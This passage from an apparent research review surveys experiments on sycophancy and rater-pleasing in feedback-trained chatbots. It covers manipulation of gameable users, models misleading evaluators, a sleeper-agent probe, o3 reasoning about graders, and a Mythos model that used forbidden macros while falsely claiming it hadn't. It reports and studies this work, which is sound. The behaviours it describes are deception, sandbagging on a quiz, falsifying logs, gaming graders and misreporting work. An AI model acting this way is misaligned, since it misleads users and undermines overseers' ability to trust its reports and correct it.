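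Using a judge to filter out harmful conversations failed in two ways. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce harmful answers from the borderline ones that remained. If users consistently rate slightly more indulgent answers higher, a chatbot can learn to be more indulgent in general, including in ways the judge would have rejected. In the booking and advice settings, the judge often failed to recognise subtle manipulation.

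The booking setting shows how a filter can change a behaviour without removing the reason for it. In one example, a user wants a weekend pass for a film festival but worries that reading subtitles will be tiring, and the booking tool returns an error. The original chatbot mentions a technical problem and offers to try again. After training on user feedback, it claims to have found a $50 pass. After training with the filter, it stops lying and tries to change the user's mind, agreeing that subtitles can be tiring and suggesting a shorter film or a trailer before buying tickets.

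This happened even though the judge could read the error message and had been told that hiding an error counted as deception. The user would eventually discover a false claim about a booking, but advice to try a trailer first contains no false statement, and the user may never learn that the booking failed. In this case, using the judge to detect deception during training made the remaining behaviour harder to detect from outside.

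Steering also makes more use of what the user has said, turning the user's worry about subtitles into a reason not to book. Claude had written worries like this into the opening messages, so the chatbot didn't have to infer them. A model with better theory of mind might infer such a worry when the user hasn't mentioned one, although the experiment didn't test this.

In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll compared the problem to whack-a-mole. If users still reward manipulation, each detector may only make the manipulation subtler. An audience member asked whether developers could train a model to recognise gameable users and exclude their ratings from training. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, because the traits that make a user gameable sometimes appear in the chatbot's reasoning. Excluding those ratings would remove the incentive to manipulate,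 but only for users the developer could identify.

### How realistic the raters were

Williams and colleagues argue that the 2% result matters as long as a small minority of real users reward harmful answers. They don't claim that their simulated users resemble the average person, and they acknowledge that parts of the set-up are artificial, such as a booking tool that always fails.

In large collections of human ratings, the general preference for agreement appears weak. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable answer led by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries. When the user made a false claim about a moral or personal matter, it led by 23.4 points in Chatbot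 Arena but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to user feedback because its voters judge answers to their own questions.

Even the 23.4-point gap is far smaller than it would be if raters, like the simulated users, wanted encouragement every time. But averages like these can't rule out the minority of such raters that the argument depends on. If 2% of raters always chose the more agreeable answer and everyone else had no preference, the gap would be only 2 points.

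Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on scores from a milder rater, a language model whose grading rubrics emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, the Llama model inappropriately agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often than when the rubrics played these values down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to favour sycophancy, so even this modest effect may be larger than usual. A grader whose rubrics emphasise kindness seems to have much less influence than one instructed to prefer harmful encouragement.

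Simulated users are also more predictable than people. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulation ranked the chatbots in roughly the same order as the participants did, but it predicted individual judgements poorly, and the simulated users were far more alike than the real ones. A chatbot can learn a group's preference more easily if everyone in the group rates alike, so targeting real users would probably take more data or better cues. Wen and colleagues studied related behaviour with human evaluators, but they did not vary theory of mind either.

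### Experiments that vary what the model knows about its rater

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies a model's theory of mind, keeps the ratings the same and measures how easily others can detect the resulting behaviour. Williams and colleagues came closest in follow-up experiments that varied the model's access to cues. They changed how users revealed themselves, while half of the users kept rewarding the same harmful answers. Nobody seems to have independently replicated the 2% result either.

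Newer models can single out vulnerable people when they have a reason to. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) gave 15 models a deploying company's instruction to pursue a sales goal. Nine open-source models exploited customers who mentioned being distressed 6.7 percentage points more often than matched customers who didn't, and those short of money 10.4 points more often. For the newest Gemini model tested, the differences were 19.4 and 21.6 points. GPT-6.1 Sol hardly pursued the goal. The models learned of the goal from a prompt, so the results don't show that ratings would teach them to do the same. They also exploited customers with little knowledge slightly less than others, so they weren't just choosing whoever was easiest to fool.

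Kirk and colleagues tested how much it helps to give a model its rater's identity. They trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same ratings from 1,500 people. One version learned a separate code for each person, which identified whose preferences to follow, and the other learned from everyone's ratings together. When some of these people came back two years later, they preferred both versions to the original model, but the individual codes added very little. The training also made the models more sycophantic.

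The small average gain from knowing the rater is evidence that much of the reward for sycophancy comes from tastes that many people share. It isn't strong evidence against targeting, because the model had only about 45 ratings per person to learn from, and because the average gain would also be small if knowing the rater mattered for only a few people.

*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) describes training that gives a chatbot an extra reward for working out what type of user it is talking to. The chatbot learned to ask about the user's type in its first turn, and its conversations became better suited to the user. So training can improve a chatbot's model of its user, but here the extra reward also changed the feedback the chatbot was trained on.

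The nearest experiment to the missing one concerns persuasion. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) trained small models to argue for a claim and rewarded them according to how far another language model moved towards agreeing with it, so the listener was also the rater. Some of the persuaders had two theory-of-mind modules. One prompted the persuader to list three likely objections, and the other predicted how strongly the listener currently held each of them. Persuaders with and without the modules were rewarded in the same way.

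The table shows how far listeners' agreement rose, in percentage points, averaged over three sets of topics. Training used only Qwen 2.5 as the listener.

| Persuader | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B without modules | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen 3B with modules | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3B without modules | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3B with modules | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

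The modules helped both persuaders with the listener they had trained on, but results with unfamiliar listeners were mixed. The Qwen persuader did slightly worse against Llama 3.1, and its score of 22.0 points against Phi-4 was barely above the 21.5 it scored before any training.

Information about the listener helped only with training. Adding it to the untrained Qwen model's prompt barely changed the model's persuasiveness, which was 8.2 points with the information and 8.4 without. Knowing the particular listener's views also mattered more than anticipating objections in general. A persuader trained with the list of objections but no predictions about the listener gained only 11.9 points, less than one trained with neither. These results support the idea that training on feedback can teach a model to use a better understanding of the rater to earn higher rewards.

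These results provide little evidence about detection. The Qwen persuader repeated itself less with the modules. It also made more concessions and fewer emotional appeals than the untrained model. Such arguments might look less manipulative to an observer, but they might also just be better arguments. The topics were controversial questions without agreed answers, so a change of mind wasn't necessarily a mistake.

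The same design could test targeted rater-pleasing directly. Researchers could give one chatbot accurate predictions of what each user wants and another chatbot shuffled predictions. They could then train both on identical sets of users in which only a few can be gamed and only subtle cues identify those few. Auditors who didn't know which chatbot was which could then try to find the harmful behaviour in each.

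## Experiments with people: misled evaluators and personalised persuasion

In most of the training experiments so far, a language model played the rater. People might fall for different tricks than a simulated user does. Experiments with human participants show that people often accept wrong or one-sided answers, and sometimes prefer them. There is weaker evidence that knowing whom it is talking to makes a model much more persuasive.

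### Evaluators against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

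The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters on stand-ins for human judgement. For the reading task, they tried two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for that problem, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests. The results of this crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

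People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. The 10 student programmers had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, reward model for the task | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programming |
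|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Verdicts that were wrong (%) | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong answers that people accepted (%) | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models became barely more accurate, if at all. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it isolates how convincing the mistakes were. In the first column, readers ended up doing worse than chance.

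The evaluators tried no less hard when judging the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Most evaluators were affected, not just a few gullible ones. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading runs, and for 90% in programming.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were sometimes easy to spot because they were inconsistent, for example defending answer A and then switching to B. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics looked more relevant. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.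 The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its layout made the error easy to find.

None of this was targeted, because the models knew nothing about individual evaluators. It didn't require much theory of mind either. A model rewarded for passing simple tests will learn to write programs that pass them, whether or not it understands why people use those tests. In-loop detection can therefore fail badly even when the model isn't modelling the rater at all.

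When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, accuracy improved and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less.

### A lie detector that didn't transfer

A program that reads the model's internal activity might catch mistakes that people miss. Wen and colleagues tried one such program, a probe that other researchers had built to catch "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. The basic version records the model's activity for a true and a false answer to a simple question, such as whether the model is a helpful AI. It takes the difference between the two as a direction, then measures how far the activity for a new answer points in that direction.

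The probe scored 99.3% at ranking the sleeper agent's bad programs above its good ones, where guessing scores 50%. Even an improved version that used a small neural network did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

Wen and colleagues conclude that deliberately induced deception may differ internally from deception that arises by accident. One possible reason is that a sleeper agent has learned to switch between good and bad code, and the switch leaves an internal trace. A model that has learned to write plausible programs has no such switch and may not even represent its program as wrong, in which case a probe for lying would have nothing to detect. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but the possibility is a reason not to rely on a detector that has only caught deliberately induced deception.

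### The dispute over the set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs in the training code may have caused much of the effect. They accept that training on feedback can reward misleading people, and Carroll had also worked on the experiment with gameable simulated users. But they doubt that the experiment they criticise shows how much this happens in ordinary training.

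Chandna and colleagues object mainly to the reading task. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When they used GPT-4o to check, about 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the shortened passages. The reward models received no passage at all. So the model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. Almost the only way to get a higher reward was to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model ended up giving the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

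The critics then gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%.

A further run complicates this apparent refutation. The critics define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises. When the shortened passages were used again and the other changes were kept, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation for the original fall. Wen and colleagues' claim also requires only that approval rises while accuracy doesn't. The critics repeated just one of the three set-ups and recruited no human evaluators, so they didn't test whether people would still be misled.

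The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect.

Wen's team defended the design in a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique. They argued that shortened inputs are common in projects without a large company's computing budget, and said they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate a person with no time to check a long source. A table in the original paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the main text never discusses the choice.

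The reply makes the experiment more useful as a test of what happens when the rater can't see the evidence. Lang and colleagues had proved that, in this situation, training can reward making failures look better than they are. But the reply also means that the experiment isn't a good guide to the size of the effect when a rater can check the answer.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern with other measures. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace test, it also increased all four measured kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

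### What raters preferred in 2023

Wen's evaluators judged whether an answer was correct, whereas raters in ordinary training say which of two answers they prefer, which leaves more room for taste. Anthropic's 2023 study of sycophancy, led by Sharma, examined such preferences using 266 common misconceptions, sorted into eight levels of difficulty. For each one, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers compared three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user.

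The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored sycophantic replies above corrections without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored explained corrections above sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

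The sycophantic replies had an advantage because each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the crowd-workers couldn't look anything up. But the crowd-workers were judging replies to somebody else's misconception, which should have made it easier to choose the truth. The 95% figure may be less alarming than it looks, because a bare correction is also a less helpful answer. The gap between 95% and 45% suggests that explaining the correction removes much of a truthful reply's disadvantage.

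The same study analysed which features predicted human choices in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

Some of that preference is legitimate, because users are often right. In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues sorted examples from the HH-RLHF data by whether the user's claim was valid. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer by 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim, but by only 3.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. On contested moral claims the lead was 14.7 points, so raters favoured agreement in some cases where it was hard to justify. A reward model trained on many valid claims could still learn to reward agreement in general.

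### When the flattered person is the judge

More recent experiments put the participant in the position of the user. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

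The sycophantic replies made people feel more in the right, by about 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments. They also made people less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about 28%, 21% and 10%. The effects were smallest in the live conversations, which most resemble real use.

Participants still rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the models more and were more willing to use them again. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, according to an earlier version of the paper (2025), sycophancy raised the rating of the reply's quality by 0.63 points, from a baseline of about 4.9, and willingness to return by 0.82 points, from about 4.2. Training on either rating would have rewarded the sycophantic model.

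The reply had a similar effect on how right people felt whether its style was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and whether they were told it came from a person or an AI. A rater who watches for a gushing tone could therefore miss rater-pleasing in a neutral reply.

It is less clear what participants noticed. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* reports that they rated both kinds of model as equally objective, while *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports that they rated the sycophantic models as less biased. Equal ratings don't prove that people couldn't tell the models apart, and the higher quality scores suggest that they responded to some difference. But they apparently didn't treat being agreed with as a sign of bias. Jurafsky, the study's senior author, thinks users know that chatbots flatter them but don't realise that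 the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic.

The bias ratings were more lopsided in political conversations. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, participants tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. If raters give lower scores to chatbots they see as biased, a chatbot that disagreed with them would tend to score lower.

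The third of these experiments separated two ingredients of sycophancy, one-sided facts and validation. One-sided facts were the main reason that people's views became more extreme and more certain, while validation was the main reason that they enjoyed the conversation. This makes the problem harder to detect through ratings, because enjoyment mostly reflects validation, the more visible ingredient. A developer who removed the compliments might make the chatbot less enjoyable but leave most of the effect on people's beliefs in place.

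### Misleading people with true examples

Selective evidence can mislead even a careful reasoner. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule about three numbers. Everyone started with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural first guess is "numbers that increase by two".

An agreeable chatbot might offer 8-10-12 next. This fits both the true rule and the user's guess, but it is more likely under the guess. If the guess allowed only 10 possible sequences and the true rule allowed 100, a user who thought the chatbot was choosing examples at random would multiply the odds in favour of the guess by ten. More such examples would make the user more confident in the wrong rule.

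Batista and Griffiths also worked out what happens across a whole population. Let p(h | d₀) be the probability that people give to hypothesis h after seeing the first example, d₀. Each person states a hypothesis drawn from those probabilities, and the chatbot generates the next example, d₁, as if that hypothesis were true. Averaged over everyone, the updated belief is

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

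On average, then, the population learns nothing, although individuals become surer of whatever they happened to guess.

The experiment gave similar results. Of the participants who used GPT-5.1 with no instructions on how to choose examples, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. When the researchers told the chatbot to confirm each guess, the figure was 8.4%, which wasn't significantly different from the default. Participants weren't rating answers, so the study doesn't show that people reward such examples. It does show that a model can mislead a user while knowing nothing about them except the guess they have just typed.

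Every example in these conversations can be true, so users have few errors to notice. An auditor could find the pattern by stating different guesses to the model and comparing the examples it gives. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for moral conflicts, asking 11 models about each dispute from both sides. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties that they weren't in the wrong. Each party sees only one answer, which might look like a considered judgement on its own.

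But sycophancy doesn't always distort decisions. In an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, AI advice on average moved people away from their initial leanings, according to an abstract quoted by Human Progress. Most of the experts surveyed beforehand had predicted the opposite. The model flattered people and favoured considerations that supported their leanings, but presumably it also told them things they hadn't thought of.

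### Does knowing the person help?

The sycophantic models in these studies agreed with whoever was using them. Testing whether personal information adds anything requires comparing a model that has it with one that doesn't. Most such experiments with people are about persuasion.

Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time when the two weren't equally persuasive. The odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81% higher than in debates between people. Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage over people wasn't statistically significant.

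Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, found much less benefit from personalisation. They ran three experiments with almost 77,000 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive, while personalisation added less than a percentage point of attitude change. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

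The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Salvi's 81% figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had without the personal data. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with AI and had enough participants to measure a very small difference. The studies also use different scales, and a large change in odds can correspond to a modest shift in opinion.

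The conversation format may also matter. Salvi's debates had fixed stages for opening arguments, rebuttals and conclusions, which gave GPT-4 few chances to learn about its opponent. In Hackenburg's freer conversations, people could explain what they thought, so even a model without a profile could tailor its next reply. A small benefit from a profile would then show only that it added little to what people had already revealed, not that understanding them was useless.

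A person's age and party may also be less useful to a persuader than their objections. In ToMAP, persuader models became more persuasive when given predictions of how strongly a listener held particular objections, but only after training. The listeners were language models rather than people.

As with ratings, a small average gain could hide a large effect on a small group. Researchers could look for such a group in a large experiment, but only if they measured whatever set its members apart. Hackenburg's result is still strong evidence that personal data doesn't make models far more persuasive with people in general.

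### Persuasion is not the same as a good rating

A persuader tries to change what someone believes, while a rater-pleaser can often do well by leaving those beliefs alone. In Rathje's third experiment, what changed people's minds differed from what pleased them, which is a reason not to treat the two as one skill. Knowing a person could help little in changing their opinion of a tax policy but help a lot in guessing which criticism of their novel they would rather not hear.

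The profile studies have the opposite gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that a matching profile makes models agree more when they shouldn't, but didn't ask people whether they preferred the resulting answers.

Hardly any of these experiments trained a model on its participants' own ratings. Wen's models learned from reward models and simple tests before the evaluators saw their work. Cheng's and Rathje's participants gave ratings, but those ratings didn't feed back into the chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues did train a reward model on earlier conversations and used it to pick the most promising of several replies, but it predicted changes in belief, not satisfaction.

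Kirk and colleagues came closest to testing this, because some of the people whose ratings trained their model later judged the result. Identifying the rater added little in their study, but the model had much less information about each rater than a chatbot would have about a user it had talked to every day for a year.

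## What developers have observed in training runs and released models

Most training experiments so far used small models and simulated users. The companies that build the leading chatbots train much larger models. They can read a model's reasoning during training and hear from millions of people after release. Their observations are less controlled than experiments, because many things change between one version of a model and the next, but they cover models that people use.

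### A flattering update that users noticed

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-known case of sycophancy in a released model. The update combined several changes that had each looked useful separately, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI later wrote that these ratings can favour agreeable answers. It didn't publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings, so it isn't clear how much of the sycophancy they caused.

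Like the trial with users, OpenAI's standard automated tests and safety reviews failed to catch the flattery. The tests gave good results, and the safety reviewers were looking for more serious dangers.

Within days of the update, users were sharing conversations in which ChatGPT praised absurd business plans. By the end of the first weekend, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly agreed that the model was too sycophantic. The company changed the model's system prompt that Sunday night and began withdrawing the update the next day.

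This was crude rater-pleasing. The flattery was so widespread that almost anyone could find it by asking for an opinion of a bad idea. The complaints came from the same public whose ratings had helped cause the problem. Users may have liked flattery in a single answer, which is all a thumbs-up rates, and tired of it only after many. Very few users rate answers, so the people who complained may also not have been the ones who gave the ratings.

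The quick discovery is weak evidence that subtler cases would be caught. If the updated model had flattered only the 2% of users who enjoyed it most, hardly anyone would have had a reason to complain, and the case might never have become widely known. The flattery may have been partly targeted even in this case. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

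### Reasoning about the grader in o3

Developers can read the answers that users see and also a reasoning model's chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, describes how the chain of thought changed while the company trained o3, a reasoning model released in the same month as the GPT-4o update. They studied a period of reinforcement learning, before any safety training, that was meant to make the model more capable.

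Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task as described. For example, a model that has to fix a program is metagaming if it starts to reason about what hidden tests will run on its code when nobody has mentioned any. In tabletop games, the word means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move, such as picking the right weapon against a monster the character has never heard of because the player has read the rulebook.

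A model can do this without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. It can also guess wrong about what the grader wants. For instance, it might recognise that it is being tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions and still conclude that obeying them would earn the reward.

Some of the tests measured alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. On these tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be facing an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over this stretch of training, although the training included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on tests of engineering skill, so the model hadn't begun to mention alignment tests everywhere. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. OpenAI has seen similar increases in more recent training runs.

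Models that reason for longer have more chances to mention a grader, so the researchers checked whether length explained the increase in metagaming. In one test, a model records readings that exceed a limit and can falsify the log. Metagaming rose steadily on this test while reasoning length stayed about the same.

The increase also depended on the consequences of the model's score. In a quiz, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain threshold would prevent its release. Signs that the model was thinking about the evaluation became much more common over training. When the researchers said instead that a score below the threshold would prevent release, the increase disappeared. The model seems to have thought harder about the evaluation when doing well would have prevented its release.

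Over the same period, the model considered a wider range of ideas about what a test might reward and searched its working environment for a grader more often. This is good evidence that training can make a model think more about its grader even when nobody intends it to. It is weaker evidence that the model understood its grader better, because the study didn't measure whether the model's guesses became more accurate. In a test where the model considered a growing number of possible rewards, it misbehaved about as often at the end of training as at the beginning.

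A search for the word "grader" would have missed some of this reasoning, because the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be judging it. The researchers discovered this only by reading many transcripts. The model also used "Redwood", the name of a safety research group, more often than "OpenAI", apparently as a loose label for anything connected with safety testing.

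### How much the transcripts show

Before its safety training, this version of o3 could respond to almost any question that touched on reward by reasoning at length about the question's purpose. Some of this reasoning had several layers, about what its developers would want it to think they wanted. Models do badly on story questions with that many layers unless they can reason at length, as this model could. Its conclusions were still unreliable, and it sometimes misbehaved because it had concluded that the developer wanted to see whether it was cunning enough.

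The model's reasoning is so tangled that it can support almost any account of its motives. The model may have wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the transcripts don't show which. This is a problem for the honest test that Redwood Research proposed, in which developers offer a model control over its own reward and see whether it accepts, because a model like this one would probably reason at length about the purpose of the offer.

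There is also a case for reading less into the transcripts. Players of a tabletop game share a rulebook that tells them what belongs to the game, but a model has only the prompt. If someone gives it a programming exercise, reasoning about how that person will judge the result may be part of interpreting the request. Whether the grading lies "outside the story" depends on what the prompt's writer intended, and the model can't determine that without reasoning about the writer.

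One published transcript shows the difficulty. The prompt quotes a question from another test and asks whether that question is part of a process developers use to oversee the model's behaviour. The phrase is vague, but the model has to choose one of the listed answers. A person answering would also have to think about who wrote the question and why.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya offered that transcript as an example of reasoning that is hard to interpret. They describe metagaming as harmless in itself, and they looked for signs of a more sinister change but found none. The model never adopted a villainous persona, and it rarely succeeded in cheating during training.

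The objection casts more doubt on the label than on the trend. The researchers gave successive versions of the model the same tests, so vague prompts can't explain why later versions discussed graders more often. But counting these passages doesn't show that they affect what a model does. Changing the model's beliefs gives better evidence, and Apollo Research and OpenAI later did this with beliefs about what a grader wanted.

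### What changed before release

o3 then went through further training, including alignment training, before its release. The table shows how often the model metagamed and misbehaved on three of the tests, as a percentage of its responses, at the end of capabilities training and at release.

| Test | Metagaming | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9 → 2.7 | 95.2 → 0.7 |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible programming task | 62.1 → 58.3 | not given |
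| Deliberately doing badly on a quiz | 23.5 → 54.5 | 1.7 → 10.8 |

The first row looks like a success because the model almost stopped both falsifying logs and writing about who might be checking. It may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may still be reasoning about the grader without writing this down. Either explanation would produce the same two numbers, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell them apart.

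The other two rows make the hopeful explanation less convincing as a general one. If alignment training had replaced thoughts about the grader with better motives, metagaming should have fallen on every test, but it barely changed on one and more than doubled on another. A model can get through alignment training by working out what it rewards, which may be easier than changing how the model reasons.

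Metagaming was rare in real use. OpenAI searched a sample of recent internal conversations with Codex, its programming assistant, and confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of them. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, it confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns. These figures come from different models and count different things, so they can't be compared. They also leave out any metagaming that the automated search missed or the model didn't write down.

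The low rates of metagaming are less reassuring about rater-pleasing than they seem, because the user is sometimes also the rater. A chatbot that reasons "she wants me to take her side against her sister" is thinking about the person it is talking to, as it should, so its reasoning doesn't count as metagaming. But it could use that thought to flatter her, and a search for metagaming would find nothing.

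### Reading what a model doesn't write

A model may have beliefs about its grader that it doesn't write down. Developers can look for them in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that translates activations into ordinary prose.

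A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. If h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction, training tries to reduce the average squared error

L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

The verbalizer earns more reward when its description leads to a smaller error, so it learns to include whatever the reconstructor needs. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

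FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions lose a fair amount.

These formulas don't reward a description for being true. The descriptions are readable largely because both parts first train on summaries of ordinary text. They often contain invented details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at several nearby words were more reliable than claims that appeared once. But they could only check claims about the text, and nobody can look up what a model believes about its grader.

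The researchers could, however, change the apparent belief and see whether behaviour changed. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a line of code in the prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the line of code, it always gave an odd number. The autoencoder's descriptions did mention the reward, so the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in them and converted both versions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's activity at one point in the prompt, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change had less effect.

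This suggests that the descriptions had captured something the model was using. But the prompt had revealed the reward, so the model didn't have to work out what its grader wanted. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had more to infer in one training episode. The task prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program declaring that it hadn't. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model was thinking about a grader and how the line might mislead it, but none of this appeared in what the model wrote.

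The tool can also pick up a model's apparent beliefs about users. Anthropic gives an example in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (a system card is a report published alongside a new model). A writer working with Mythos 5 became furious about mistakes in its drafts and sent it abuse. In its written reasoning, the model called the complaints legitimate, but the autoencoder's descriptions of the same passage presented the user as manipulative and abusive, and the assistant as giving in to pressure. If those descriptions are right, anyone reading only the written reasoning would misunderstand how the model saw its user.

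In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model had apparently inferred from slight cues that the user was a native speaker of that language, long before it began to answer. They traced this to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Training had accidentally taught the model to guess a fact about its user and tailor its answer to the guess. That training didn't use ratings, but the model's behavior resembles that of the chatbot that learned to encourage people who wore red armbands.

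### Grader awareness in Mythos 5

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to study grader awareness in programming tasks from Mythos 5's training. The version it studied differed from the released one in important ways, and Anthropic warns that results for the released model could be significantly different.

For each attempt at a task, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's output and had the autoencoder describe the activation at each. A language model then searched the descriptions for signs of grader awareness. If 1% of descriptions mentioned a grader by mistake, independently of each other, about 40% of attempts would have at least one false alarm among their 50 descriptions. The researchers therefore ran a second check on the flagged descriptions, using the surrounding text and a summary of the task.

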